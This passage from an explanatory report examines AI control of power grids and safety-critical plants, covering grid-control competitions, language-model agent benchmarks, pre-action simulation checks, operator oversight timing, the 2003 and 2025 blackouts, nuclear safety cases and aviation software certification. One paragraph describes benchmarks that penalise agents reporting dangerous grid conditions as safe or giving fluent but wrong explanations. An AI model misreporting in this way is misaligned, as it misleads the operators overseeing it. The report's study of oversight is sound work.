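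*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analysed the larger of the 2020 competitions. Each program had to run a grid for a simulated week in five-minute steps, and a run ended as soon as any customer lost power. The program could see every power flow, choose among more than 70,000 switching actions, and change generation. In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable energy varied, and the programs did not know the test values in advance.

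A program scored 0 if it lasted as long as one that did nothing and 80 if it completed the week. The last 20 points were for reducing the cost of energy losses, and no program earned any. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06 over 24 test weeks. In the track with an opponent, every program failed to complete the same nine weeks, nearly all of them in winter, when demand was high. In the other track, every program failed to complete the same seven weeks, all with 27% or 32% renewables. The higher figure was slightly above the training range of 10% to 30%.

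Baidu's team cut the list of actions to 1,000 and trained a neural network to choose among them. The team then gained about ten points by using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to the network and keeps the successful ones. But the runner-up in the renewables track used no learning. Its program simulated up to 200 useful actions in a fixed order and scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu. All of the top ten teams in both tracks, including those that used reinforcement learning, simulated actions before carrying them out.

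Later programs searched further ahead. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tested a method based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which searches through possible sequences of moves. On a small simulated grid with 14 substations, their best version kept the power on for an average of 98.43% of a four-week period, compared with 91.8% for a strong method without the search and 10.5% for doing nothing.

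The 98.43% is the share of time survived, not the share of weeks without a blackout. If the failed runs collapsed halfway through on average, about 3% of all runs failed, which would mean a blackout about every two and a half years. That would be a poor record for a national grid, although it is an excellent competition result. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not sufficient, and that much of the useful intelligence may come from the search and hand-written rules.

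### Language-model agents for grid studies

Since 2025 researchers have also tried general-purpose AI agents, mostly for the studies that engineers do before or alongside real-time operation. These studies rely mainly on the power-flow calculation, which works out voltages and line loads from demand, generation and connections. *GridMind* (2025) reports that all the language models it tested found the best generation pattern within the limits every time on a standard grid with 118 buses (connection points, each roughly a substation). The models called a conventional solver for the mathematics, so the result mostly shows that they could use the tool correctly.

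A harder task is to repair a case in which the power-flow calculation finds no solution, which can indicate that voltages would collapse. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) includes 46 such cases on each of two simulated grids. The agents could adjust generator voltages, transformer settings and voltage-support devices in at most ten small steps. On the 89-bus grid, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 82.6% of the cases when it had to write down all its steps in advance and 100% when it could test each step in the simulator. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 repaired 47.8% and 100% under the same two conditions.

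Mansutti and colleagues found that splitting the work among three copies of a model did not help. The strongest models still succeeded 100% of the time but cost about twice as much. The success rate of DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 63.0% to 15.2%, largely because it often failed to submit its answer in the required format. Although this fault has nothing to do with electricity, in a control room it would still mean that no action arrived.

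The 100% success rate came from cases that all had a known solution within the ten steps, and each model tried each case only once. With 46 successes in 46 cases, the true failure rate could still be nearly 8%. Mansutti and colleagues left voltage limits out of the definition of success and reported them separately, so a grid counted as repaired could still have voltages outside the normal band.

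Two other test suites focus on how an agent might mislead an engineer. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses a program that recalculates the physics of each answer and ignores the agent's explanation, so a fluent but wrong argument gets no credit. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) adds penalties for "false-safe" results, where an agent reports a dangerous condition as safe. A false-safe result is worse than a false alarm because it gives the operator a reason to stop looking for the problem.

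None of these trials put an agent in control of a live grid. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) comes somewhat closer to practice, although its system is a tool for studies and not for switching lines. It connects agents to PSS®E, a commercial program that grid engineers use, through an interface that restricts which functions the agents can call.

### Simulating an action before carrying it out

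The main safeguard in this field is to test each proposed action on a physical model of the grid. A full version would work like this:

1. Software estimates the current state of the grid from measurements.
2. It applies the proposed action to a copy of the model and calculates the new flows and voltages.
3. It removes each important element from that copy in turn, to check that the grid would still meet the N-1 rule.
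4. If any limit is broken, it rejects the action. Otherwise the action goes to the operator or to the equipment.
5. After the action, it compares the real measurements with the prediction.

Checking an action with a power-flow calculation is more reliable than the check in DeepMind's cooling trials, where neural networks predicted the action's effect. The calculation uses known physical laws and works the same way whether a person, a learned controller or a language model proposed the action. But it has to run before the action is carried out to prevent harm. In one example in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent disconnects a line, finds that the voltage is now too high at two buses, and then lowers the generator settings to correct it. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a live grid customers' equipment would be exposed to the high voltage until the agent corrected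 it.

The safeguard also looks better in research than it would in a control room. RestoreBench uses the same solver and settings to preview an action and to judge the result, so the preview can't be wrong. A real grid can differ from its model. An engineer may have entered a line's properties incorrectly, or a switch may be open when the database shows it as closed. Line ratings assume that the ground beneath the line is clear, and the 2003 blackout showed that this isn't always true.

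Missing measurements cause a related problem. Software can estimate a missing measurement from nearby ones, but if several are missing or one is badly wrong, it may find no consistent state of the grid to simulate. This is most likely to happen during a disturbance, when lines are switching quickly and communication links may have lost power.

Computing time limits how thoroughly an AI's proposed actions can be checked. Suppose an AI considers 200 actions on a grid with 5,000 elements. Testing each action against the loss of each element would take a million calculations. At a hundredth of a second each, they would take nearly three hours on one processor, or 100 seconds on 100 processors. Engineers can shorten the list by testing only the most dangerous losses, but the check then depends on which losses they choose. An ordinary power-flow calculation also describes the grid only after it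 has settled, and simulating the seconds before that takes much longer.

### How much time each kind of oversight needs

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish human approval of each action, supervision by a person who can override the system, and operation without a person. They add a role they call human-in-command, in which people set the goals and limits in advance. It is useful to separate out one more arrangement, in which people review what the system has done afterwards. The times below are rough estimates:

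| Oversight | What the person does | Time needed | Possible use on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Checks the proposal and confirms it | Usually minutes | Reconnecting customers, changing a substation's layout |
| Supervision with a veto | Watches, and stops or reverses an action | Tens of seconds to minutes | Routine adjustments on a calm day |
| Review afterwards | Reads the records and corrects the limits | Hours or days | Small, reversible voltage corrections |
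| None during operation | Sets and tests the rules beforehand | None during the event | Disconnecting a faulty line within a fraction of a second |

Operator approval is more practical for grids than for the water works at Hwaseong, which has thousands of outputs a day. Baidu's winning program made 299 substation changes over the 24 simulated weeks of the opponent track, or fewer than two a day. The rate was somewhat higher while the grid was running, since the program did not complete every week. But the changes cluster when the grid is under stress, which is also when operators have the most alarms and phone calls. One of the other leading programs made up to 15 changes in a row. An operator who approves the first change in such a sequence needs to know what the rest will do to the grid, since stopping halfway could leave it worse off than before.

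*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a fairly careful approval process. The assistant ranks possible actions in under three seconds, the operator tests them in a power-flow simulation, and nothing happens until the operator confirms one. The operator's check takes up most of the total time, and the benefit of requiring approval depends on that check.

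Giving operators a veto over an AI system's actions is relatively easy, but it is also easy to overestimate how much protection this provides. Suppose the system announces an action and carries it out 60 seconds later unless someone objects. An operator who needs 15 seconds to notice the message, 30 to understand it and 45 to check it will object 30 seconds too late. The delay must be longer than the operator needs to respond but shorter than the time until the grid reaches a limit, which is impossible for some events.

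### What automated advice does to the people who receive it

People also tend to rely too much on automated advice, which is known as automation bias. They miss problems that the system did not report, or follow its advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors. Students did a simulated flying task, some with only their instruments and some with an automated aid as well. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although their instruments showed the correct reading.

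The experiment tested students in a laboratory. Certified grid operators have years of training and colleagues in the room, so the size of the effect in a control room could be quite different. Still, the experiment gives reason not to count a person as an independent check merely because they see the AI's output.

Some interfaces are designed to keep the operator's attention. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compares two groups in a simulated chemical control room, one with AI suggestions and the other with only written procedures. When a suggestion changes, a box blinks until the participant clicks to acknowledge it. The blinking makes the participant more likely to see the new suggestion, but the click does not show that anyone has compared the suggestion with the instruments.

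AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing AI assistants for operators of power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluating them, along with simulated cyberattacks and failures and methods for measuring workload and trust. The project's open-source assistant, AINETUS, combines reinforcement-learning agents with a screen on which operators can question the recommendations. LF Energy, which hosts open-source software for the energy industry, presents it as a way to extend rather than replace operators' judgment. The workload and trust measurements will probably be more informative than another survival score, provided the project tests what operators do when the advice is wrong.

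### August 2003: time to act, but no alarm

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how supervision fails when people don't know that their tools have stopped, although it involved no AI. According to the official US-Canadian investigation, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working at about 2:14 p.m. Nothing on the screens showed the failure, so operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in order.

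Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load, but it touched the trees because FirstEnergy had let them grow too tall. Operators at other companies called to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff trusted their own screens for too long. Just before 4:06 p.m., another major line overloaded and disconnected, and within minutes the failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power.

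The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been a second check. That afternoon, its software for estimating the state of the grid failed to find a solution because it lacked the correct status of a line elsewhere. An analyst corrected the problem but forgot to switch the automatic calculation back on, and the software did not work properly again until two minutes before the fatal overload. An AI that tested its actions on this model would have lacked the same information, even with an accurate physics engine.

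People had almost an hour to act between the loss of the first line and the start of the rapid collapse. The investigators concluded that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, but nobody understood that it was necessary. An AI assistant that filters alarms could leave operators similarly unaware if it fails without warning. It needs a separate signal showing that it is working, and operators need some raw measurements that don't pass through it.

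### April 2025: measurements, but no time

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 unfolded much faster. According to a factual report published that October by an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, power and voltage swung back and forth twice in the half hour before the collapse. Operators connected more lines and reduced exports, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage.

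At 12:32:57, a connection in the Granada area tripped, cutting off about 355 MW of generation. More generators in southern Spain disconnected from around 12:33:17. Generators normally disconnect when the voltage is too high for their equipment, but some of these had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss could push it higher. The lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21, and the collapse was complete at about 12:33:24.

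The whole sequence took 27 seconds, in which time an operator might have read the first few alarms. Current language-model agents would not have done better. In RestoreBench, GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 92.5 seconds per case when it used the simulator, on a grid that did not change while it worked. Automatic plans for disconnecting customers acted in both countries but could not stop the collapse. They respond to falling frequency, but the problem here was high voltage, which disconnecting customers tends to raise further.

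Zetto and colleagues cite this blackout as an example of the danger that motivates research on AI control, but their controller addresses overloaded lines. They found that it learned best when it received only the line loads, and they recommend leaving out other measurements such as voltage angles. Fast automation helps only if it measures the right quantity and can change it, and a controller that received only line loads would have had no direct information about the rising voltage.

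### Closed-loop control and the case for speed

Grid operators mostly present AI as a source of advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes tools that give operators insights and recommendations to help them decide faster. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, sees enormous potential in AI but expects that realizing it will take time. TenneT, the Dutch and German transmission operator, has a recommendation tool called GridOptions in its control room. After their competition, Marot and colleagues, several of whom work for grid operators, also envisaged assistants rather than a fully autonomous system.

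The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada. These standards show where a closed-loop AI system would have difficulty, though they were not written for AI. NERC requires certified people in real-time operating posts and an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Operators have at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back within its most critical limits. Since the 2003 blackout, NERC has also begun to require a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software has failed.

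NERC does allow automatic action by remedial action schemes, which detect conditions that engineers have defined in advance and respond without waiting for a person, for example by disconnecting a generator when a certain line fails. The owner must submit a new or functionally modified scheme for review before using it. A learned controller fits this arrangement badly because its designers may be unable to list the conditions under which it will act. If it retrains every day, as the cooling controller did, each new version might need another review.

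The case for faster automation is nevertheless strong. CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, points to data overload and the growing mental workload of operators. Wind and solar power change quickly, and an operator who must approve everything can cause delays. Sharma and Pursiainen accept operation without a person for tasks where people are physically too slow, such as balancing load within milliseconds, as long as the design ensures functional safety. Grids have already used relays for decades to disconnect a faulty line before anyone in the control room could notice the fault.

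But the need for speed is a better argument for automation in general than for AI. The relays follow fixed rules that engineers can test in advance, and a generator that automatically adjusts its voltage would have been more useful in April 2025 than an AI system in a distant control room. Learned controllers have their clearest advantage in choosing among thousands of switching actions, a slower task in which the operator often has several minutes to check the choice.

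The two can work together. An AI could use those minutes to calculate how to respond if a particular line fails, and engineers could test the response on several models, including one that covers the first few seconds. An operator would then approve the response as a rule, with an expiry time, for simple local equipment to carry out if the line does fail. The operator would have time to think before the failure, and the equipment could act immediately when it happened, but only for failures that someone had prepared for in advance.

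## Nuclear regulators and the safety case

A North American grid company has to submit a new remedial action scheme for review before using it. Nuclear operators have to justify in advance almost everything that could affect safety. In the UK they do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

British law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the operator. The main goal is to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. The operator must then convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that it has done so. According to ONR's *Safety cases*, a 2026 guide for inspectors, a site licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

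The safety case develops with the plant. An early version sets out hazards and design principles, the version before construction has to show that the detailed design is safe, and the version before operation covers the plant as built. The operator then normally reviews the whole case at least every ten years. Modifications between reviews need their own justification, and retraining an AI model would presumably count as a modification.

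### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that the operator has to show is true. One example from ONR is that nuclear fuel stays intact, and so keeps radioactive material in, during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The evidence might be calculations, test results or operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including any assumptions. If it assumes that a valve closes within ten seconds, the safety case must also lead to a maintenance rule that requires testing the valve.

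ONR expects a safety case to identify its own weaknesses and uncertainties. The case should also disclose any significant use of AI in writing it or analysing safety.

Suppose a nuclear plant has a cooling pump and an identical standby. An AI reads the pumps' vibration and temperature and recommends when to overhaul them. The main claim is that using the AI does not make a loss of cooling more likely. A short case might support it like this:

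| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements cover what the AI has to do | It must warn of bearing wear four weeks before a pump fails; existing checks cover other faults | A hazard study that maintenance staff have reviewed |
| 2. The AI meets them when it enters service | It recognised wear in failures that engineers had kept out of its training | 44 past bearing failures, all detected in time |
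| 3. It will keep meeting them | The model stays fixed, and engineers retest it after replacing a sensor or pump | Monthly comparisons of its forecasts with inspections |
| 4. Staff can recognise and reject bad advice | They see the raw readings and may overrule the AI | A trial that included deliberately wrong advice |
| 5. Bad advice cannot by itself stop the cooling | The AI can bring an overhaul forward but not postpone it; a separate alarm and the standby pump remain | Software permissions, and test records for the alarm and standby |

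Claims 1 to 3 follow a mock case in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on trials with industry. The case should also include the limitations of its evidence, such as the fact that the 44 failures came from older pumps at other plants.

The safety case depends mostly on claim 5. If the AI is useless, the plant still has the maintenance schedule it had before. But much of the saving from this kind of software comes from skipping overhauls that a fixed schedule would require. If the company later starts postponing overhauls on the AI's advice, claim 5 becomes much weaker, even though the AI's role is still only advisory.

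### The same AI in control of the pump

Now suppose the AI starts and stops the pumps and sets their speed. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a stopped pump is not a safe state.

Claim 5 fails because a wrong output can cut the flow of water within seconds. If the AI also decides when the standby pump starts, one error can disable both pumps. Claim 4 fails too, because operators no longer receive advice they can reject. They would have to notice a wrong pump speed and take over in time, and the trial with bad advice did not test whether they can.

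The other three claims need new content. The requirements have to cover start-up, power cuts, failed sensors and periods when one pump is out for repair. ONR warns that if requirements are incomplete, a risk assessment has no clear basis for deciding what counts as a failure. The 44 bearing failures are evidence that the AI recognises wear, but almost no evidence about whether it can control a flow of water.

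Claim 3 is less obviously a problem, but an AI that controls the pump affects its own input data. If it runs the pump faster than people did, the vibration and wear will change, and the readings may drift away from those in its training data even though the model has stayed the same.

The operator could restore much of claim 5 by adding a protection system that starts the standby pump when flow is low, using its own sensor and taking no commands from the AI. The safety case then depends on how reliable that system is and how much of that reliability the operator can prove.

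### Sizewell B and the limit on software claims

British engineers and regulators faced this problem with ordinary software at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk that began operating in 1995. Its primary protection system runs on computers, and its secondary system does not. The minister Michael Spicer told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1989) that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults".

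The primary system has four channels, and it acts when any two of them call for action. Suppose each channel independently fails on 1 demand in 1,000. The system fails only if at least three channels fail at the same time, and the chance of that is about

4 × (1/1,000)³ = 4 × 10⁻⁹,

or 1 in 250 million. But a programming error common to the channels could disable all of them on the same demand. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, report that the rates assigned to such common-cause failures, and not random failures, limited the reliability claimed for both systems.

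ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) limits the reliability that can be justifiably claimed for any single computer-based safety system to one failure in 10,000 demands, however many channels the system has. The 2008 edition set the same limit. ONR would consider a stronger claim if advances in software engineering supported it.

A second system has to make up the difference. In an example with invented numbers, a fault occurs once a year and the computer system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, so an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. Adding a separate system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 reduces this to once in 10 million years, as long as nothing disables both. If the fault occurs only once in 10,000 years, the computer system alone limits accidents to about once in 100 million years. This is why the secondary system at Sizewell B only has to cover the more frequent faults.

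A second safety system is useful only if it differs enough from the first. When the plant needs two different systems for its most important safety functions and one of them uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without a computer. By the same logic, a second neural network would be a poor backup for an AI controller, especially if it learned from the same data.

### How much testing a claim needs

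ONR recommends statistical testing, in which engineers put the system through simulated demands that resemble real ones. A system that fails on a fraction p of demands has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent tests in a row. To be 99% confident that p is no higher than 1 in 10,000, engineers need enough tests to bring that chance down to 1%:

n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 46,000.

At one test a minute, this takes about 32 days. A claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,600 tests, and a claim of 1 in 10 needs 44, which is the number of bearing failures in the pump example. These figures assume that no test fails.

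For a learned controller, making the tests resemble real demands is harder than running enough of them. Engineers can easily generate 46,000 simulated faults, but if the simulator leaves out a type of sensor fault, running more tests in it will not show how the controller responds to that fault.

Without a robust justification, ONR generally won't accept a claim that a computer-based system fails on fewer than about 3 in 10 demands. It is also wary of operators who combine several weak systems to claim high overall reliability. Three AI monitors that each miss 30% of faults would together miss only 2.7% if their errors were unrelated. But shared software errors are hard to rule out, so for low-integrity systems like these, which are not full safety systems, ONR would normally accept a combined figure no lower than about 10%.

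### Production quality and independent checking

An operator needs two kinds of evidence to justify a better figure. The first, which ONR calls production excellence, covers how the supplier specified, wrote and tested the software. For the second, independent confidence building, people independent of the supplier examine the finished product, preferably with different methods. Strength in one can partly make up for weakness in the other, but both have to be sound.

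At Sizewell B, Westinghouse supplied the software for the primary protection system, and the operator, Nuclear Electric, reviewed and analysed it extensively. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers one part of this work, an analysis of the code without running it. Nuclear Electric's engineers also presented a paper on verifying that the program stored in memory chips matched the source code.

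If independent checkers find many faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

Applying this to a neural network would be difficult. Production excellence starts from a complete and unambiguous specification, but engineers often use machine learning because they can't write one. Independent checkers would also learn little from reading the code, since the network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training. They would have to rely more on tests and on inspecting the training data.

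### The regulators' work on AI

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States set out principles for AI in a joint paper, CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024), which they state is neither a requirement nor guidance. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, the 27-page paper covers human and organisational factors, existing nuclear systems and the management of AI from design to deployment. The paper also sorts uses of AI by how autonomous the AI is and how serious a failure would be. The pump example shows why both matter, since the same model changes category when it gains control.

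World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes the regulators as noting that AI could be "dynamically retrained" to benefit from new information. MeriTalk reports that they also call the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow and methodical process for making changes. Their joint paper leaves each country to decide how to reconcile AI's pace of change with that process.

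The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) included a scale of autonomy in its 2023 strategic plan for AI. At level 1, the AI assists human decisions, and at level 2 it augments them. At level 3 the AI decides under human supervision, and at level 4 it decides without human intervention. The maintenance assistant belongs at level 1 or 2, which are hard to tell apart, and the pump controller belongs at level 3 or 4.

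The NRC has also been looking for gaps in its own rules. Its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes a meeting on how the existing framework applies to AI, one of a series held to prepare for safety reviews of future applications. A study the NRC commissioned from Southwest Research Institute found gaps in the agency's guides, for example where they assume a person will carry out an action.

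ONR and the Environment Agency have examined specific cases in more detail through sandbox trials, in which they discuss a realistic application with companies before anyone applies for approval. ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023) lists the first two applications as a robotically operated glovebox and AI that supports or challenges claims about structural strength. At the time, the regulators said there was little established good practice to compare such systems with, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*.

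### Welds, sludge and waste

The second round of trials, which ended in March 2026, covered only models that do one task and stay fixed after training. One group of companies discussed AI that checks X-ray images of welds for defects. A radiographer would look at every image in which the AI found a serious defect, but only at a sample of those it cleared. The target is to detect at least 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence.

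By the same formula, detecting 29 defects in a row would be enough to meet this target. Even that many may be hard to collect, because good manufacturing produces few defects to train or test on. The developers trained and tested the models only on images with defects, so the results can't show how often the models would reject a sound weld.

The sampling is a greater concern, because every missed defect ends up among the cleared images. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show serious defects and the AI misses 10 of them. A radiographer who samples 5% of the cleared images will find, on average, 0.5 of the 10 missed defects. Sampling is therefore not a strong check on missed defects, and the safety case needs another safeguard, such as a pressure test.

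The other group dealt with nuclear waste. One proposed system analyses video of falling drops of sludge to estimate how runny it is, then recommends how far to fill a storage container. The target is to get at least two out of every three drops right, and qualified staff decide how full to make the container. In another, AI identifies particular items that people now pick out by hand, and a conventional detector then measures the radioactivity of the ones it finds. The AI currently detects about 80% of these items, while the manual process makes no errors in where the waste goes. If the detector checks only the items the AI has found, it can't catch the remaining 20%.

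ONR found no fundamental reason why these designs would be incompatible with its rules. This is a modest result because ONR based it on limited information, does not present it as a formal position, and still expects each company to show that its finished system is safe. In some proposals, the AI also had little influence on safety because other steps would partly mitigate its errors.

ONR also commissioned research which found that researchers have not yet identified suitable ways to assure the safety and security of AI where a failure would have significant consequences. The findings were more favourable for AI combined with other technology. Sizewell B similarly combined its software with other technology.

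Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes a similar exercise by the Nuclear Energy Agency, in which participants developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time.

### What operates today

ONR finds only limited examples of AI in nuclear operations in the UK or abroad, particularly in support of safety-related functions. In 2024 PG&E, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, announced a generative AI tool that searches documents for the plant's staff. This would be level 1 on the NRC's scale. The UK trials concerned systems still under development. Waste sorting could become fairly autonomous, but none of these systems would control a reactor.

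A member of the public asked the NRC whether it had in mind AI that calculates fuel depletion and then withdraws control rods automatically. The NRC replied that it was preparing for potential future applications.

### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Some AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases for their most advanced models, but safety engineers disagree about how well safety cases work. In the best-known failure of a safety case, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review published in 2009, found that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years.

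ONR reproduces Haddon-Cave's criticisms of safety cases in its guide. He found that poor safety cases are long and hard to read, give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and can be written by consultants who have never seen the equipment. The Nimrod case could be fully accessed from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer, and operators at the aircraft's base did not know the original case existed. He also criticised cases that set out to argue that an aircraft is safe without examining what could make it unsafe.

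In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised safety cases mainly because they ask engineers to start from the conclusion that a system is safe. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, so she argued that engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety. Such evidence is hard to get in the nuclear industry, where serious accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of countries that use safety cases with countries that do not.

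AI probably makes the problem worse, because a learned model can easily produce impressive but misleading evidence. In DeepMind's building trials, for example, someone could have cited the early model's accurate energy forecasts in a safety case without noticing that its predictions didn't depend on the controller's actions. AI can also write long safety cases quickly, which could add to the unread paperwork that Haddon-Cave complained about.

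Defenders of safety cases reply that the remedy is independent challenge. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose list of common traps Haddon-Cave endorsed, wrote that a good case needs people who can criticise its assumptions as well as people who can write it, and that the critics are too often missing. But appointing a reviewer isn't enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticised the company for supporting work it had not properly checked.

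Another remedy is to record doubts in the safety case, as ONR requires. For the pump, the operator could list "the AI has never seen this type of bearing" as an open doubt and prohibit using the AI on such pumps until someone has resolved it. This gives a reviewer something specific to test. It doesn't help with doubts nobody thought of, so the operator still needs a separate hazard study that starts from what could go wrong.

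The regulator can also refuse consent. Before Sizewell B opened, a minister told Parliament that inspectors would not consent to operating the primary system's software until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*. The power to refuse gives the operator a reason to look for weaknesses before the inspectors do, but it depends on inspectors who understand the technology and are free to refuse.

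Both conditions need attention with AI. Sandbox trials help inspectors learn, but the 2026 project also had the stated aim of speeding up AI deployment. ONR leaves formal decisions to a separate regulatory team, which should reduce the risk that people who helped develop an idea feel committed to approving it. The government has also called for simpler safety cases, and ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the new guide as part of the response. Shorter cases would answer some of Haddon-Cave's complaints, provided operators cut the repetition and leave the doubts in.

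## Certifying learned software for aircraft

British nuclear operators have to argue for the safety of each plant, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation limits how reliable they may claim any one computer system to be. Aviation regulators set a numerical target for each dangerous failure of an aircraft's systems, but for software they require manufacturers to follow a strict development process rather than prove a failure rate. Machine learning fits this process badly because training replaces the part of the work that the process was designed to control.

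### How the consequence of a failure sets the rigour

Engineers designing a large passenger aircraft list the ways each function could fail and sort the failures by their effects. The category determines how rare the failure has to be, and usually how carefully the team has to develop the software involved:

| Category | Effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Development level |
|---|---|---|---|
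| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously or fatally injured, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, heavier workload | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or more work | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The target of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation that regulators made decades ago. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ an hour. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them. They also ruled out any design in which a single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe.

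Engineers can estimate a failure rate for a hydraulic pump, because pumps wear out and airlines keep records. A program with an error in it fails every time it meets the conditions that trigger the error, and nobody knows how often those conditions occur. DO-178C (2011), which the US standards body RTCA wrote with its European counterpart EUROCAE, therefore lists what developers have to do and gives no failure rate for the result. It has 71 objectives for level A software, 62 for level C and 26 for level D.

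Many of these objectives concern tracing. The team breaks each system requirement into detailed software requirements, then links every piece of code to the requirement it carries out. These links reveal requirements that have not been implemented and code that no requirement calls for. The team also derives its tests from the requirements and measures how much of the code they exercise. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If some code never runs during these tests, a requirement or a test is missing, or the code should not be there.

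### Why a trained network breaks the tracing

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A conventional program for this job might contain a line that rejects any altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, and a reviewer could match that line to a requirement. A neural network instead contains many numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Nobody can match a single weight to a requirement, because nearly every weight affects nearly every recommendation.

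*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why measuring code coverage doesn't help either. The code that runs a network multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and repeats this layer by layer. A single test case runs all of this code, so a team could report 100% coverage after testing only one flight condition.

Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, do not regard these networks as random, because a fixed network responds consistently to similar inputs. But its logic comes from correlations in the training data, not from requirements that people wrote. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned standard for machine learning in aviation, likewise states that people can't directly understand the design of a complex model or trace its details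 to what the aircraft needs.

### Why testing alone cannot fill the gap

The obvious alternative is to fly the software until its record speaks for itself. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in 1993 why this can't work for the most critical functions. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is no higher than 10⁻⁹ an hour, engineers need a T that brings this chance down to 5%:

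T = −ln(0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

A thousand aircraft flying without pause would take about 340 years to log the required 3 billion hours. If one failure occurred in that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then corrected the software, they would have to restart the count because the corrected software would be a new version.

Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of the software that check one another. As with the channels at Sizewell B, this helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently, and confirming that would take about as much testing as before. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already run 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

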